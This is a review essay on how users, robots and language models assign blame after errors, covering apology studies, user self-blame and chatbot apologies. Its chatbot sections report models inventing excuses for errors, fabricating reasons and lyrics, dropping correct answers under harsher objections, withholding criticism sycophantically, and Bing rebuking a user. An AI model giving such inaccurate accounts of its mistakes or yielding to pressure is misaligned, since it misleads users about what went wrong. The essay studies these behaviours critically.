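An apology goes further than the rule requires, because it puts the fault on the computer. In *Toward a More Civilized Design* (2004), Jeng-Yi Tzeng used guessing games to study apologetic computers and concluded that apologies could improve users' experience. *Do You Care If a Computer Says Sorry?* (2012), by Park and colleagues, also treats apologetic messages as a question of user experience.

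In 2010, Mahir Akgun, Kursat Cagiltay and Deniz Zeyrek studied how apologetic error messages and users' moods affect users' appraisal of their own performance. This self-appraisal is closer to blame than liking the program is, and it differs from how well users actually perform.

A change in how users rate their own performance is hard to interpret without knowing who caused the error. Suppose someone types a date in the wrong format, reads an apology and then rates themselves more highly. If the form gave no hint of the right format, the apology may have relieved them of unfair self-criticism, but if the format was printed beside the box, the apology may have distracted them from a mistake they could easily avoid next time.

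An agent that says "sorry" can go on to blame the user or to admit fault, so experiments are easier to interpret when the agent states which of the two is at fault.

### Taking the credit and passing on the blame

Users may not need much protection from blame. People tend to take credit for successes and blame failures on other people or circumstances, which psychologists call self-serving bias. Jia, Wu and Sundar, in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, trace this bias to the wish to maintain self-esteem. They cite research suggesting that it matters most when people are being watched, have chosen freely or care a lot about the result. A person who asks an assistant to move a meeting has chosen freely, but usually has no audience and little self-esteem at stake.

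Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass asked in 1998 whether people use computers as scapegoats, and Alexander Serenko asked the same in 2007 about interface agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. Moon and Nass found that people were less inclined to take credit for success and blame the computer for failure when the computer's personality resembled their own.

Jia and colleagues tested the bias on 31 college students, who went on a treasure hunt with a phone app. The researchers encouraged them to see the app as an intelligent teammate. When the students came back, they were told they had come either first or 68th out of 74 players. The researchers had assigned these ranks at random, regardless of how the students had performed.

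A self-serving student would take responsibility for first place and blame the app for 68th. Overall, winners and losers did not differ significantly in what they attributed to themselves (p = 0.06) or to the app (p = 0.15). The pattern depended on how sociable the students said they were. Less sociable students claimed more control over the game after winning than after losing, as the self-serving bias predicts. But they also attributed less intention to the app after losing, whereas the bias predicts more. Jia and colleagues suggest that these students saw the whole team as dysfunctional. Among more sociable students, winning or losing made less difference and sometimes had the reverse effect.

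This is weak evidence about blame. Thirty-one people is a small sample for an effect that differs by personality, and the study measured each attribution with a single question. Students rated whether the app "deliberately acted in the given way" and whether they themselves had felt in control of the game. A student could feel out of control without thinking anyone was at fault. Jia and colleagues also point out that losing a treasure hunt hardly matters, so the students had little reason to defend themselves.

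Larger samples show that people's own decisions can affect how they see an agent. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot inspected each building and recommended whether to wear protective gear, but people could ignore its advice. The researchers had scripted its sensor readings and recommendations, so people who worked with the same version did better or worse only because of their own choices.

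In the first experiment, 199 people made 24 choices each, and those who chose correctly more often nevertheless rated the robot's benevolence and integrity higher. Each additional correct choice went with a benevolence rating about an eighth of a point higher on a seven-point scale, after the researchers controlled for the robot's version and how often people followed its advice. Ability ratings had no clear relation to the number of correct choices, but only 78 people had answered all the ability questions.

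People may do this to protect their self-esteem, since those who died in the simulated café may feel less bad if they believe the robot never cared about them. A simpler explanation is that people who did well are in a good mood and rate everything more generously. Gurney and colleagues lean towards the influence of feelings and connect it with a general habit of explaining events by someone's character instead of their situation. Either way, a low rating for an agent may partly reflect the user's own bad luck or bad decisions, so an experiment on blaming replies needs to give every group the same failure.

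People sometimes also blame a machine to spare somebody else. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, had participants chat with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and controlled whether the two reached agreement. Some participants used an ordinary messaging app, and others used one that suggested replies. When the conversation failed, participants held their partner less responsible if the app had offered suggestions, and part of the blame seemed to move to the AI.

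The title refers to a term that the researcher Madeleine Elish introduced for the reverse case. She argued that a human operator often absorbs the blame for a complex system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, almost all the blame went to the operators, despite known trouble with the plant's filters and a control panel that represented the plant's condition badly. So people don't always blame the machine, even when they can see that one was involved.

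### Users who blame themselves

People can suffer from speech recognition faults that aren't theirs. Bohus and Rudnicky's booking system, for example, often misheard non-native speakers. A person who keeps hearing "Sorry, I didn't catch that" while others get through easily has some reason to wonder whether their own speech is to blame.

In 2021 Zion Mengesha and colleagues published a diary study of African Americans' experiences with speech recognition errors. The errors made participants think about their race and where they came from, and left them feeling that the technology was not for people like them. They changed the way they spoke so the systems would understand them. Adapting in this way is a sensible way to get a message sent, but it leaves users doing the repair when developers hadn't prepared the recogniser for their speech.

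People who change their speech for a recogniser don't necessarily blame themselves, since they may alter their vowels even if they think the recogniser is badly made. Kimi Wenzel and colleagues came closer to measuring the harm to users in a 2023 experiment. They randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant that made either many errors or few. Among Black participants, those who met many errors were more self-conscious and had lower self-esteem and less positive feeling than those who met few. White participants didn't show this pattern.

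This experiment supports Shneiderman's claim that failures make users feel inadequate for Black participants, but not for white participants who faced the same failures. A likely reason is that the errors reminded Black participants of other times when people had treated their speech as the problem. A designer who tested the assistant only on white users might have concluded that its errors did no such harm.

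Black participants who encountered many errors also rated the technology less favourably. So a user can think less of a machine and feel worse about themselves at the same time, and a bad rating for an assistant doesn't rule out that the user also blames themselves.

Wenzel and Geoff Kaufman followed this up in 2024 with interviews and design activities involving 16 multicultural users of voice assistants. One of their proposals for repairing the harm is to redirect blame, so that users don't take the failure as a judgement on their speech. Shneiderman had a similar aim when he encouraged novices to be angry with designers. He hoped to teach the public, whereas Wenzel and Kaufman would build the message into the assistant.

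### Blaming someone else's prompt

With text assistants, people can also blame the way a user wrote the request. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented exchanges in which an AI did something wrong. In one, it planned a holiday in Hawaii that included flying dogs and a hotel inside a volcano. In another, it harshly criticized a person who had asked for a confidence boost.

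Banks wrote the scenarios around the AI's misconduct, but in every one some participants blamed the human. They thought the person should have understood the AI's limits or stopped using it. More experienced users often attributed the problem to poor prompting. One complained that "the person did not give clear parameters" for what she wanted. Others blamed the programmers.

Some participants who disliked the Hawaii exchange instead criticised the AI for following up badly on a vague prompt. On a grounding account, they have a point, because a helper can ask about a vague request. The participants who blamed the prompt seem to expect users to make their requests fully clear before sending them.

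These interviews don't show that experienced users blame themselves. The participants were judging a stranger in an invented chat, and it's easier to tell someone else that they should have been clearer. If the self-serving bias applies, the same people may be less strict about their own prompts. But people who have learned that careful wording often gets better results may well suspect their own wording first when a request fails. We can't tell from Banks's study which is more likely, and it relies on a small sample and a single analyst. It does show that familiarity with assistants doesn't reliably make people sympathetic to the user.

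### One reply, two users

Because people start from such different views of a failure, an apology can correct one user and mislead another. If a voice assistant hears "Thursday" as "Friday" and the speaker blames their own accent, "Sorry, I misheard you" moves the speaker's view towards the truth. But the user who typed "my Friday meeting with Sam" believes the assistant moved the wrong meeting because it's useless. "Sorry, that was my mistake" supports that view and leaves the user unaware that the request fitted two meetings.

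The user-blaming reply, "You didn't say which", would help this second user but mislead someone who already thinks they are hopeless with computers.

A made-up example shows why averages can hide this. Suppose a fair observer would split responsibility for the moved meeting equally between user and assistant. Ana thinks 80% of it is hers, and Ben thinks only 20% is his. After the assistant apologises, each accepts 20 percentage points less.

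| User | Own share before | Own share after | Distance from a fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 60% | Falls from 30 to 10 points |
| Ben | 20% | 0% | Rises from 30 to 50 points |

Before the apology, the average answer was exactly right, although Ana and Ben were both wrong. Afterwards the average is 30%, and a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the apology had distorted people's judgement. It distorted Ben's but improved Ana's. If the researcher had recruited ten people like Ben for every Ana, the improvement would barely have shown in the average.

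Real samples can be lopsided in this way. A company that tests its voice assistant mainly on people the assistant understands well will meet few users who have learned to suspect their own speech. It might then decide that apologies are unnecessary, or that users should be reminded to speak clearly. For people whose speech the recogniser handles badly, that reminder would confirm the false belief that the errors are their fault.

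An assistant usually can't tell whether users blame themselves or the assistant. Some reveal their view by writing "sorry, I worded that badly" or "you got it wrong again", and a reply could take account of that. But a speaker may slow down and drop their accent without explaining why. If the assistant then recognizes their speech better, they may conclude that the accent was the problem all along.

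## Whom do today's language models blame?

When a user complains about an answer, a language model rarely tells them they are at fault. It usually says something soothing, sometimes apologises, and often repeats its earlier answer. Its apologies therefore don't reliably show who caused the failure.

### Stock apologies and invented reasons

Some chatbot apologies would fit any conversation. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, quote one from November 2023 in which ChatGPT apologised "if my previous response was unclear" or had failed to meet the user's expectations. With the "if", ChatGPT avoids admitting any fault, since the response may have been clear. The mention of expectations also leaves open the possibility that the user expected too much.

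Other apologies are more specific but no better founded. One user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by writing that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been, and promised correct information "this time". It thus accepted that its earlier answer had been wrong without knowing what the question was.

Magnus and colleagues also describe a user who asked a Llama model for links to its sources. The model refused and apologised for any inconvenience. When asked why, it said that links might breach copyright or look like an endorsement, and it repeated the apology. The user objected that this made no sense, and the model apologised again, this time admitting a specific error. It withdrew the copyright explanation and said that its training data contained no web addresses, which is hard to believe of a model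 trained on text from the web. The user had no more reason to trust this explanation than the first.

### How users press for an explanation

Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, studied what users do once they have caught a chatbot in an error. The material was WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT between April 2023 and April 2024. Erdal found 24 in which a user pursued an error over several turns, and analysed six of them closely. Users held the model to account in four main ways:

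| What the user does | Example | How the model replies |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects it | "isn't it 8758 not 11195?", about an asteroid's number | Apologises and agrees, but gives no reason for the error |
| Asks for something they already know | The lyrics of a hymn | Invents lyrics twice, then says that many versions exist |
| Suggests a reason for the error | "did you hallucinate?" | Denies it and mentions "an error in the information provided" |
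| Complains | "I have to find it myself", after three dead links | Apologises and says the link may have changed "since I last checked" |

In the last two replies, the model blames a third party, and it seems to have made this up. It had never checked the link. When the user with the asteroid question asked where the wrong information came from, the model replied that there was no specific source and that it might have mixed up two facts.

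In another conversation, a user opened with a long prompt meant to get round the model's restrictions, which told it to make up answers it didn't know. After receiving several dead links, the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" The model said yes, and the user called this a "dick move". The user was partly responsible for the invented links, but the model confessed to them as if they were a trick.

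Whether a model apologises seems to depend on how the user frames the problem. One user was getting help with a paragraph about a Canadian court case. When they wrote "that is incorrect", the model apologised and told them they were right. They later asked it to rewrite the paragraph without another incorrect detail, and it made the change without apologising.

A model can also agree with contradictory complaints. Erdal retells an experiment by Pütz and Esposito in which ChatGPT said that 9791 was not prime. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised, said it had misspoken and correctly called 9791 prime. When asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised for the confusion and went back to the wrong answer.

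Erdal's collection can't show how often models apologise, because 19 of its 24 conversations came from a search for replies with "apolog" near the start. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had no web access in these chats, whereas current assistants can open a link before offering it.

### Are these apologies at all?

Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots' apologies aren't genuine. They use the philosopher Nick Smith's account of a "categorical" apology, the weightiest kind, which has twelve features. These include accepting responsibility, feeling regret and committing to not repeating the wrong. A bank's recorded apology to callers on hold has hardly any of these features, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology is no better, even though it is longer.

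Magnus and colleagues admit that something can fall short of Smith's ideal and still be an apology, so they add two arguments. The first is that an apology, like an umpire's call, is an act performed with words, and that it requires attitudes about oneself. A chatbot writes "I" because people do, which on their view doesn't give it such attitudes. The second, a moral argument, is that an apology repairs a relationship only if the person giving it can answer for past conduct and decide to behave differently. Many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, and even if one did better next time, its apology wouldn't have expressed a decision to improve.

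Magnus and colleagues know of no scholar who defends the opposite view. There is more disagreement about whether something less than a real apology could still be useful. Some philosophers hold that we can pretend a chatbot's statements are assertions, because doing so teaches us about the world. Magnus and colleagues reply that pretending a chatbot is sorry only teaches us about an imaginary chatbot. But they allow that a system's apologies would carry information if it apologised more for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none.

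*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of the research, takes a more practical view. It lists twelve components of an apology, including an explanation, responsibility (defined as "appropriate self-assignment of blame") and an offer of repair. As well as comforting the recipient, an apology can help them work out where the misunderstanding arose and how far to trust the system in future. On this view, "I picked the 10 a.m. meeting without asking" is useful whether or not the system is sorry, as long as the statement is true.

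### What happens when the complaint is wrong

On both views, it matters whether apologies correspond to actual mistakes. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* with 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered 210 questions and then faced objections written from templates, whether or not its answer was right. The objections ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". About 96% of the first answers to factual questions were correct, so nearly all the objections calling those answers false were mistaken.

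The models kept their original claim in 65% of all 32,340 replies, which also covered explanations and advice. They softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. Their manner was usually more yielding, as they apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies and openly pushed back in 2.3%.

About a third of the replies contained an explicit apology. The models softened, dropped or replaced their claim in 41% of the replies with an apology and in 32% of those without one, so an apology was a weak sign that the answer had changed. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% after mild objections to 42.4% after strong ones, although the stronger objections only made the same criticism in harsher words and added no evidence. By Magnus and colleagues' test, these apologies reflected the user's tone more than the model's mistakes.

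Models varied widely in how often they dropped their claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. The objection closest to blame was that the model's advice could cause real harm. When faced with this objection, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 percentage points less often than usual, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its claim 19.9 points more often. Giving way may be sensible here, because the user may know something about their situation that the model doesn't.

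Alnasser and colleagues used another language model to label the replies. Its labels matched a human expert's on 97% of apologies but only 71% of judgements about what had happened to the claim, mostly because a softened claim is hard to tell from an unchanged one. The finding about apologies is therefore more reliable than the exact split between kept and softened claims.

### Sparing the user

A model that takes too much blame may also assign too little to the user. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, looked for this in 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Seven models first commented on each post as an account of someone else's behaviour, then received the same post as a message from the user.

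Models that had criticised the stranger often failed to criticise the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7% of its critical judgements and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%. Llama criticised the user in only 4% of the cases where it had cleared the stranger, and Claude never did. Telling the models that the user had lately been lonely raised the share of withheld judgements by an average of 12.9 percentage points.

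Part of the gap may come from the instructions. Li and colleagues asked for a comment on the narrator's actions in the first condition but sent only the post in the second, so a model might have left out a judgement because they hadn't asked for one. The instructions can't explain why loneliness made a difference, since the request was the same with and without it. A quarrel with a sister-in-law is also unlike an ambiguous calendar request, and a model that avoids blaming users for the quarrel might still tell them that their request was ambiguous.

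*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models also mix agreement with disagreement when they correct plain factual errors, which can hide the correction. They correct a false statement more readily when asked to check it than when it comes up in a request for information, so they sometimes leave errors uncorrected that they can detect. They also push back less against a false statement attributed to a textbook than one attributed to a friend. Similarly, a user who asks to move "my 4 p.m. with Sam" when no such meeting exists might get a friendly reply in which the correction is easy to miss.

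### Where the habit may come from

Models learn the form of an apology from human writing, in which people often say sorry when told they are wrong. Later training could strengthen the habit. Developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two replies. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well with this second model.

If raters like to hear that they are right, they will favor replies that agree with them even when they are wrong. They might prefer "I'm so sorry for the confusion" to "You didn't say which meeting," which explains more but sounds rude. An unnecessary apology does them no harm, and when they can't tell whose fault a failure was, they have little to judge by except tone.

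The first part of this account has good support. In 2024 Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their choices sometimes rated a well-written reply that agreed with the user's mistake above a correct one. But Sharma and colleagues also found that language models already flattered users before preference training began, so that training can't be the only cause.

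Training can make the problem worse. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warmer, the models became less accurate and agreed more with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. The differences that Alnasser and colleagues found between models didn't correlate with capability, which also suggests that developers' training choices matter. But none of these studies varied the preference training and then counted whom a model blamed for a breakdown, so it remains a reasonable guess that raters' preferences cause excessive self-blame.

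### Bing in 2023 and Gemini in 2025

Language models have sometimes blamed users instead of politely apologising. In February 2023, a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where a recent *Avatar* film was showing. Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and that the film wasn't out yet. When the user said that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. It then told them, "You have not been a good user", and invited them to apologise.

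Microsoft said that week that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. The company soon limited conversations to five turns. Its explanation fits the *Avatar* exchange poorly, because that exchange had fewer than 15 questions and the user had been fairly polite. Microsoft also attributed part of the problem to users, for talking too long or in the wrong tone. The simplest account of the *Avatar* failure is that the model was wrong about the date and treated a correct objection as misconduct.

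In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini blamed itself in extreme terms. Users posted screenshots in which it failed at programming tasks, wrote that it was quitting, and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and the universe. In one, it repeated "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that Gemini was not having that bad a day and called the behavior an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix.

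A loop explains why Gemini kept repeating a phrase, but not why the phrase was an insult to itself. Whatever the cause, for a user who wanted to know what was wrong with their code, Gemini's self-criticism was no more useful than Bing's rebuke.

### What developers ask for

Developers now publish documents describing how their models should behave. *Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, asks Claude to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them as a mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-flagellation. It also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". An assistant that followed this after the Friday mistake would say that it had moved a meeting without checking which one the user meant. It would not apologise for an error it hadn't made just to calm somebody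 down.

OpenAI's guidance, the Model Spec, deals more with preventing the wrong action. The October 2025 edition distinguishes misunderstanding a task from understanding it but carrying it out badly (OpenAI, 2025). Its example of misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It advises the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The Spec lists misunderstanding as a risk of the assistant's behaviour, whereas *ReIn* classes ambiguous requests as user errors.

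OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of that intent. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed advice on style, because it wants more capable models to use judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. It presumably now leaves the wording of apologies to the models.

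These documents are evidence of what the companies want. Anthropic writes that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere" to the constitution. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to find where its own models depart from its Model Spec. Both companies ask their models to be honest about mistakes, which a model can do only if it can work out what the mistake was.

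### Can a model tell what went wrong?

A user's objection often doesn't contain enough information to locate the fault. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of someone booking a flight who says "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant records this as a flight *before* 6 p.m., asks about other things, and eventually proposes a flight the user rejects. The rejection shows that the proposal was wrong, but not which of several earlier interpretations caused the problem.

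Their method, Loci, works backwards from everything the user might have wanted. For each possibility, it checks which of the assistant's interpretations would have ruled it out. An interpretation's score is the total probability of the possibilities that it excludes:

c_i = Σ b(x) [1 − ℓ_i(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wanted x, given the conversation and the rejection, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if interpretation i allows x and 0 otherwise.

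Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant took "Friday" to mean this Friday and "Sam" to mean Sam Lee, and the user rejected the result. Three meetings remain possible:

| What the user may have meant | Probability | Excluded by "this Friday" | Excluded by "Sam Lee" |
|---|---|---|---|
| This Friday, Sam Ortiz | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Next Friday, Sam Lee | 0.2 | Yes | No |
| Next Friday, Sam Ortiz | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

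"This Friday" scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 and "Sam Lee" scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. The scores add up to more than 1 because both interpretations could be wrong. Loci drops an interpretation that scores very high, checks a doubtful one with the user and keeps the rest. Here the assistant would look at "Sam Lee" first.

Morosini and colleagues compared Loci with asking a model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find its own misreadings after it had reached a wrong answer in a guessing game. Recovery took 41% fewer exchanges on average when Loci chose which interpretations to check than when the model chose, possibly because whatever led the model to misread an answer also affected its diagnosis. But this is a small model from 2024, so the result is little evidence of how well the newest ones would do.

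The design is also limited because the formal model assumes that what the user says always fits what they want, and that they don't change their mind. Loci can therefore identify which of the assistant's interpretations was wrong, but it can't attribute the breakdown to the user misspeaking.

Work on teams of AI agents has a similar gap. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step whose error made the system fail. Models do poorly when asked for that step directly, and the study examines whether they lack the ability to identify it or encode the answer but fail to express it. Every step in its transcripts is an agent's output, so the failure can't be attributed to the person who set the task.

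Some of the apparent failure may come from expecting a single answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a breakdown can have several defensible causes. When the researchers sampled a model's diagnoses many times and allowed for more than one, the model did well, and its reasoning agreed closely with that of human experts. The Friday mistake, for example, had two causes. A model that answered "the request" half the time and "the guess" the other half would look unreliable on a test with one right answer, although each answer would be partly correct.

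The reliability of a model's account of its own error depends on the kind of claim it makes. Erdal argues that a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier reply, so its explanations are no more reliable than the errors they explain. This seems right for "I misspoke" or "I mixed up two facts", which describe a process that the user can't inspect and the model probably can't either.

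It's too sweeping for claims about the record. An assistant can check "Your request fitted two meetings", "the search returned both" and "I moved one without asking" against the conversation and its search results. Most of Zhao and colleagues' earlier agents could report the number of matches when asked, so an assistant may well have the facts it needs to describe the Friday mistake accurately.

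## How do people judge an assistant that blames itself, them or someone else?

Language models apologise readily, and in experiments people prefer an agent that blames itself to one that blames them. But most of these experiments didn't include a reply that blamed nobody, and in those that did, self-blame had little clear advantage over it. Blaming a third party pleased people in some experiments and put them off in others.

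### Agents that blame their partners

In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?*, Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010) had people teach a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed poorly, then blamed the person, itself or the two of them as a team. People reacted strongly and consistently against the robot that blamed them. They preferred the robot that blamed itself to the ones that blamed them or the team. Uchida and colleagues' android instead shares blame by alternating between blaming itself and blaming the user.

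To find out which judgements become less favourable, *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021) paired each of 60 students with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a game. The partners took turns counting objects in ten pictures, supposedly competing with other teams for a gift card. A screen then showed every pair that they had come sixth and which partner had scored higher. Pepper remarked on the result and added either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". An experimenter behind a room divider controlled what Pepper said.

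In a second round, each pair had to decide whether a picture contained more black or more white. Pepper contradicted the player on four out of five pictures, and the player entered the final answer. The study measured reliance by how often players deferred to Pepper, and used a questionnaire for the other measures. In the table, η² is roughly the share of the variation in a measure that depended on whom Pepper had blamed.

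| Measure | η² | p |
|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 0.26 | < 0.001 |
| Social trust (is Pepper trustworthy?) | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Willingness to work with Pepper again | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| Giving way to Pepper's answers | 0.06 | 0.068 |
| Trust in Pepper's performance | 0.04 | 0.135 |

The self-blaming Pepper did significantly better on the top three measures. The other two differences weren't significant, so there is no clear evidence that players relied on it more or thought it better at the task. But the study can't rule this out, because with 30 people in each group it would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about half the time. Some players also said they had tried to balance their own answers with Pepper's, which has more to do with fairness than with trust.

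Van der Hoorn and colleagues also observed that almost everyone Pepper blamed was indignant. When Pepper blamed itself, most people ignored the remark and a few felt sorry for the robot.

An on-screen agent produced similar results. In *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp had 36 people, mostly students, play a Tetris-like puzzle game with a virtual agent called Sam. They had to fill enough lines to enter a top-ten list, but the researchers had designed the list so that everyone failed.

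In half the conditions, Sam blamed the user. It looked angry at the end and said, "Now it is your fault that we lost!" It added that the two would have played better if the user had placed the blocks differently. In the other half, Sam looked regretful and said, "Now I am somehow responsible for our failure!" It explained that a virus had stopped it from concentrating, apologised and promised that this would not happen again.

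On five-point scales, people rated the self-blaming Sam as more trustworthy than the accusing one (3.81 against 2.55) and were keener to play with it again (4.00 against 2.33). They didn't rate it as significantly more competent (3.12 against 2.90). In a separate game, they could give Sam up to four coins, each of which would double in value. They gave the self-blaming Sam 3.47 coins on average and the accusing one 2.50, but the difference wasn't significant. People whom Sam accused also reported more shame and annoyance.

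Sam had much less effect on whom people held responsible. About half (53%) blamed both players, and the answers did not differ significantly between the two versions. So people may come to dislike an agent that blames them but not change their minds about what went wrong.

It's hard to tell what people liked about the self-blaming Sam. It accepted some responsibility, but it also apologised, made a promise and looked sorry. It blamed a virus too, which is closer to an excuse than an admission. The accusing Sam did none of this and looked angry. Buchholz and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a third version of Sam that blamed itself without trying to repair trust.

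Whether self-blame earns trust as well as liking is less settled. In *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction*, Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014) also compared a robot that blamed the user, itself or the team, and concluded that blame affects trust. Van der Hoorn and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people trust a robot more when it admits mistakes, but Buchholz and colleagues report that trust in that study did not differ significantly between the three kinds of blame. Zhang (2021) found that theories of how people attribute causes explain only part of how trust in robots recovers.

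### Does it matter whether the blame is correct?

In half of van der Hoorn and colleagues' games, Pepper accurately blamed the partner who had scored lower on the screen, and in the other half it wrongly blamed the one who had scored higher. The accuracy of the blame made no significant difference by itself to any of their measures.

People may have liked false self-blame best. Pepper seemed friendliest when it blamed itself despite having scored higher, though the test for this pattern narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). A similar test for how human Pepper seemed was significant (p = 0.038). Taken at face value, these results suggest that an agent can gain goodwill by taking the blame for other people's mistakes.

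The design of the experiment allows a duller explanation, however. The table shows which partner had the higher score in each version.

| Whom Pepper blamed | Was the blame correct? | Who had scored higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | No | Pepper |
| Itself | Yes | The player |
| The player | No | The player |
| The player | Yes | Pepper |

The tests behind these results compare the top and bottom rows with the two in the middle. Pepper had outscored the player in exactly those two rows, so the tests can't show whether people liked the false self-blame or liked having a partner that is good at the game.

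Suppose people gave Pepper 4 points for friendliness when it blamed itself and 3 when it blamed them, plus half a point whenever it outscored them. Pepper would get its highest rating, 4.5, when it falsely blamed itself after outscoring them, even though nobody in this example cares whether the blame is correct. Van der Hoorn and colleagues note that differences in performance may have affected how players saw the robot.

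"Correct" also has a limited meaning, because the researchers made up the scores. Players who thought they had counted quickly and accurately may have found even the "correct" accusation unfair. And unlike "You didn't say which", the accusation gave them no information they could use. An experiment on Pepper's remark therefore can't show how people would react to accurate and useful criticism.

### Blaming the road, the engineers or Microsoft

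An agent can avoid accusing the user without accepting blame itself. Jonsson, Nass and colleagues, in *Don't Blame me I am Only the Driver*, tested this in a driving simulator, which ran a racing game on a PlayStation 2. A recorded voice commented on the driving of 36 people in one of three ways:

- **Blaming the driver:** "You should slow down when taking these curves."
- **Blaming driver and car together:** the same sentence with "we" in place of "you".
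- **Blaming the surroundings:** "These curves require slow speed."

To measure attention, the researchers asked people to say "honk" as soon as they heard a horn. People who heard comments about the surroundings responded fastest, even faster than people who drove without a voice. They also rated the voice highest for quality. People the voice blamed directly liked the car least.

This comparison is cleaner than those with Pepper and Sam because each version of the voice gave similar advice. Changing the grammatical subject was enough to affect how people behaved as well as what they thought. The comments came at random, though, so a driver might hear "You are driving too fast" on a slow lap. People may have disliked the accusations partly because they were often false.

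"These curves require slow speed" also barely counts as blame, since nobody thinks the curves did anything wrong. It tells the driver to slow down without saying who has failed to, so its success is evidence for giving advice without an accusation. People who heard it didn't seem to shirk responsibility either. When they later judged who was responsible in a set of imaginary situations, they accepted more responsibility themselves than people who had heard "we".

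Clifford Nass, who worked on the driving study, tried a more obvious scapegoat, Microsoft, in his version of Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office and that many users hated. If a user said an answer hadn't helped, the new Clippy acted angry, suggested, "Let's tell Microsoft how bad their help system is," then opened an email to the company and urged the user to be tougher. In an account on Gizmodo, Nass describes showing it to 25 computer users. *The Social Psychology of Handheld Devices* (Nass, 2009) reports that people loved the new Clippy and were furious with Microsoft. Nass concluded that it's important to find the right scapegoat, though Microsoft was clearly the wrong one for its own product.

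Blaming a third party did not help the assistant in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an experiment by Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022). The 37 participants, whose average age was about 22, each ordered groceries and other goods from five simulated voice assistants. Every assistant got one item wrong by confusing two meanings of a word, such as a hair bow and an archery bow. When a participant reported the error, the assistant said "Let's try that again" and found the right item. One assistant said nothing more, and the other four apologised. Participants rated each assistant on five-point scales.

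| Reply after the correction | Key wording | Admitted the mistake as its own | Likeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, self-blaming | "I confused the items because there are multiple items for this keyword" | 4.57 | 4.26 |
| Casual, self-blaming | The same reason, and a joke that agents "understand ones and zeros better" | 3.81 | 3.68 |
| Serious, blaming engineers | They "must have made an error in the system update last night" | 2.16 | 3.60 |
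| Casual, blaming engineers | Much the same, plus "Sometimes I don't know what they're doing behind my back" | 1.92 | 3.49 |
| No apology | None | 2.54 | 3.81 |

People were less willing to use the assistant that seriously apologised and blamed its engineers (3.24) than the one that never apologised (3.81). Mahmood and colleagues conclude that a bad apology is worse than none. But none of their assistants blamed the user, so the result does not show whether people resent an assistant for blaming its engineers as much as for blaming them.

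The assistants' wording may also explain the low score. Those that blamed engineers added, "They frequently update my knowledge base," which suggests that something else may soon break. An online shopper could sensibly avoid such an assistant even if they didn't mind the excuse. The self-blaming assistants gave a specific and accurate cause, because the word did fit two items, while the engineers were invented. The responses therefore differed in truthfulness and information as well as in whom they blamed.

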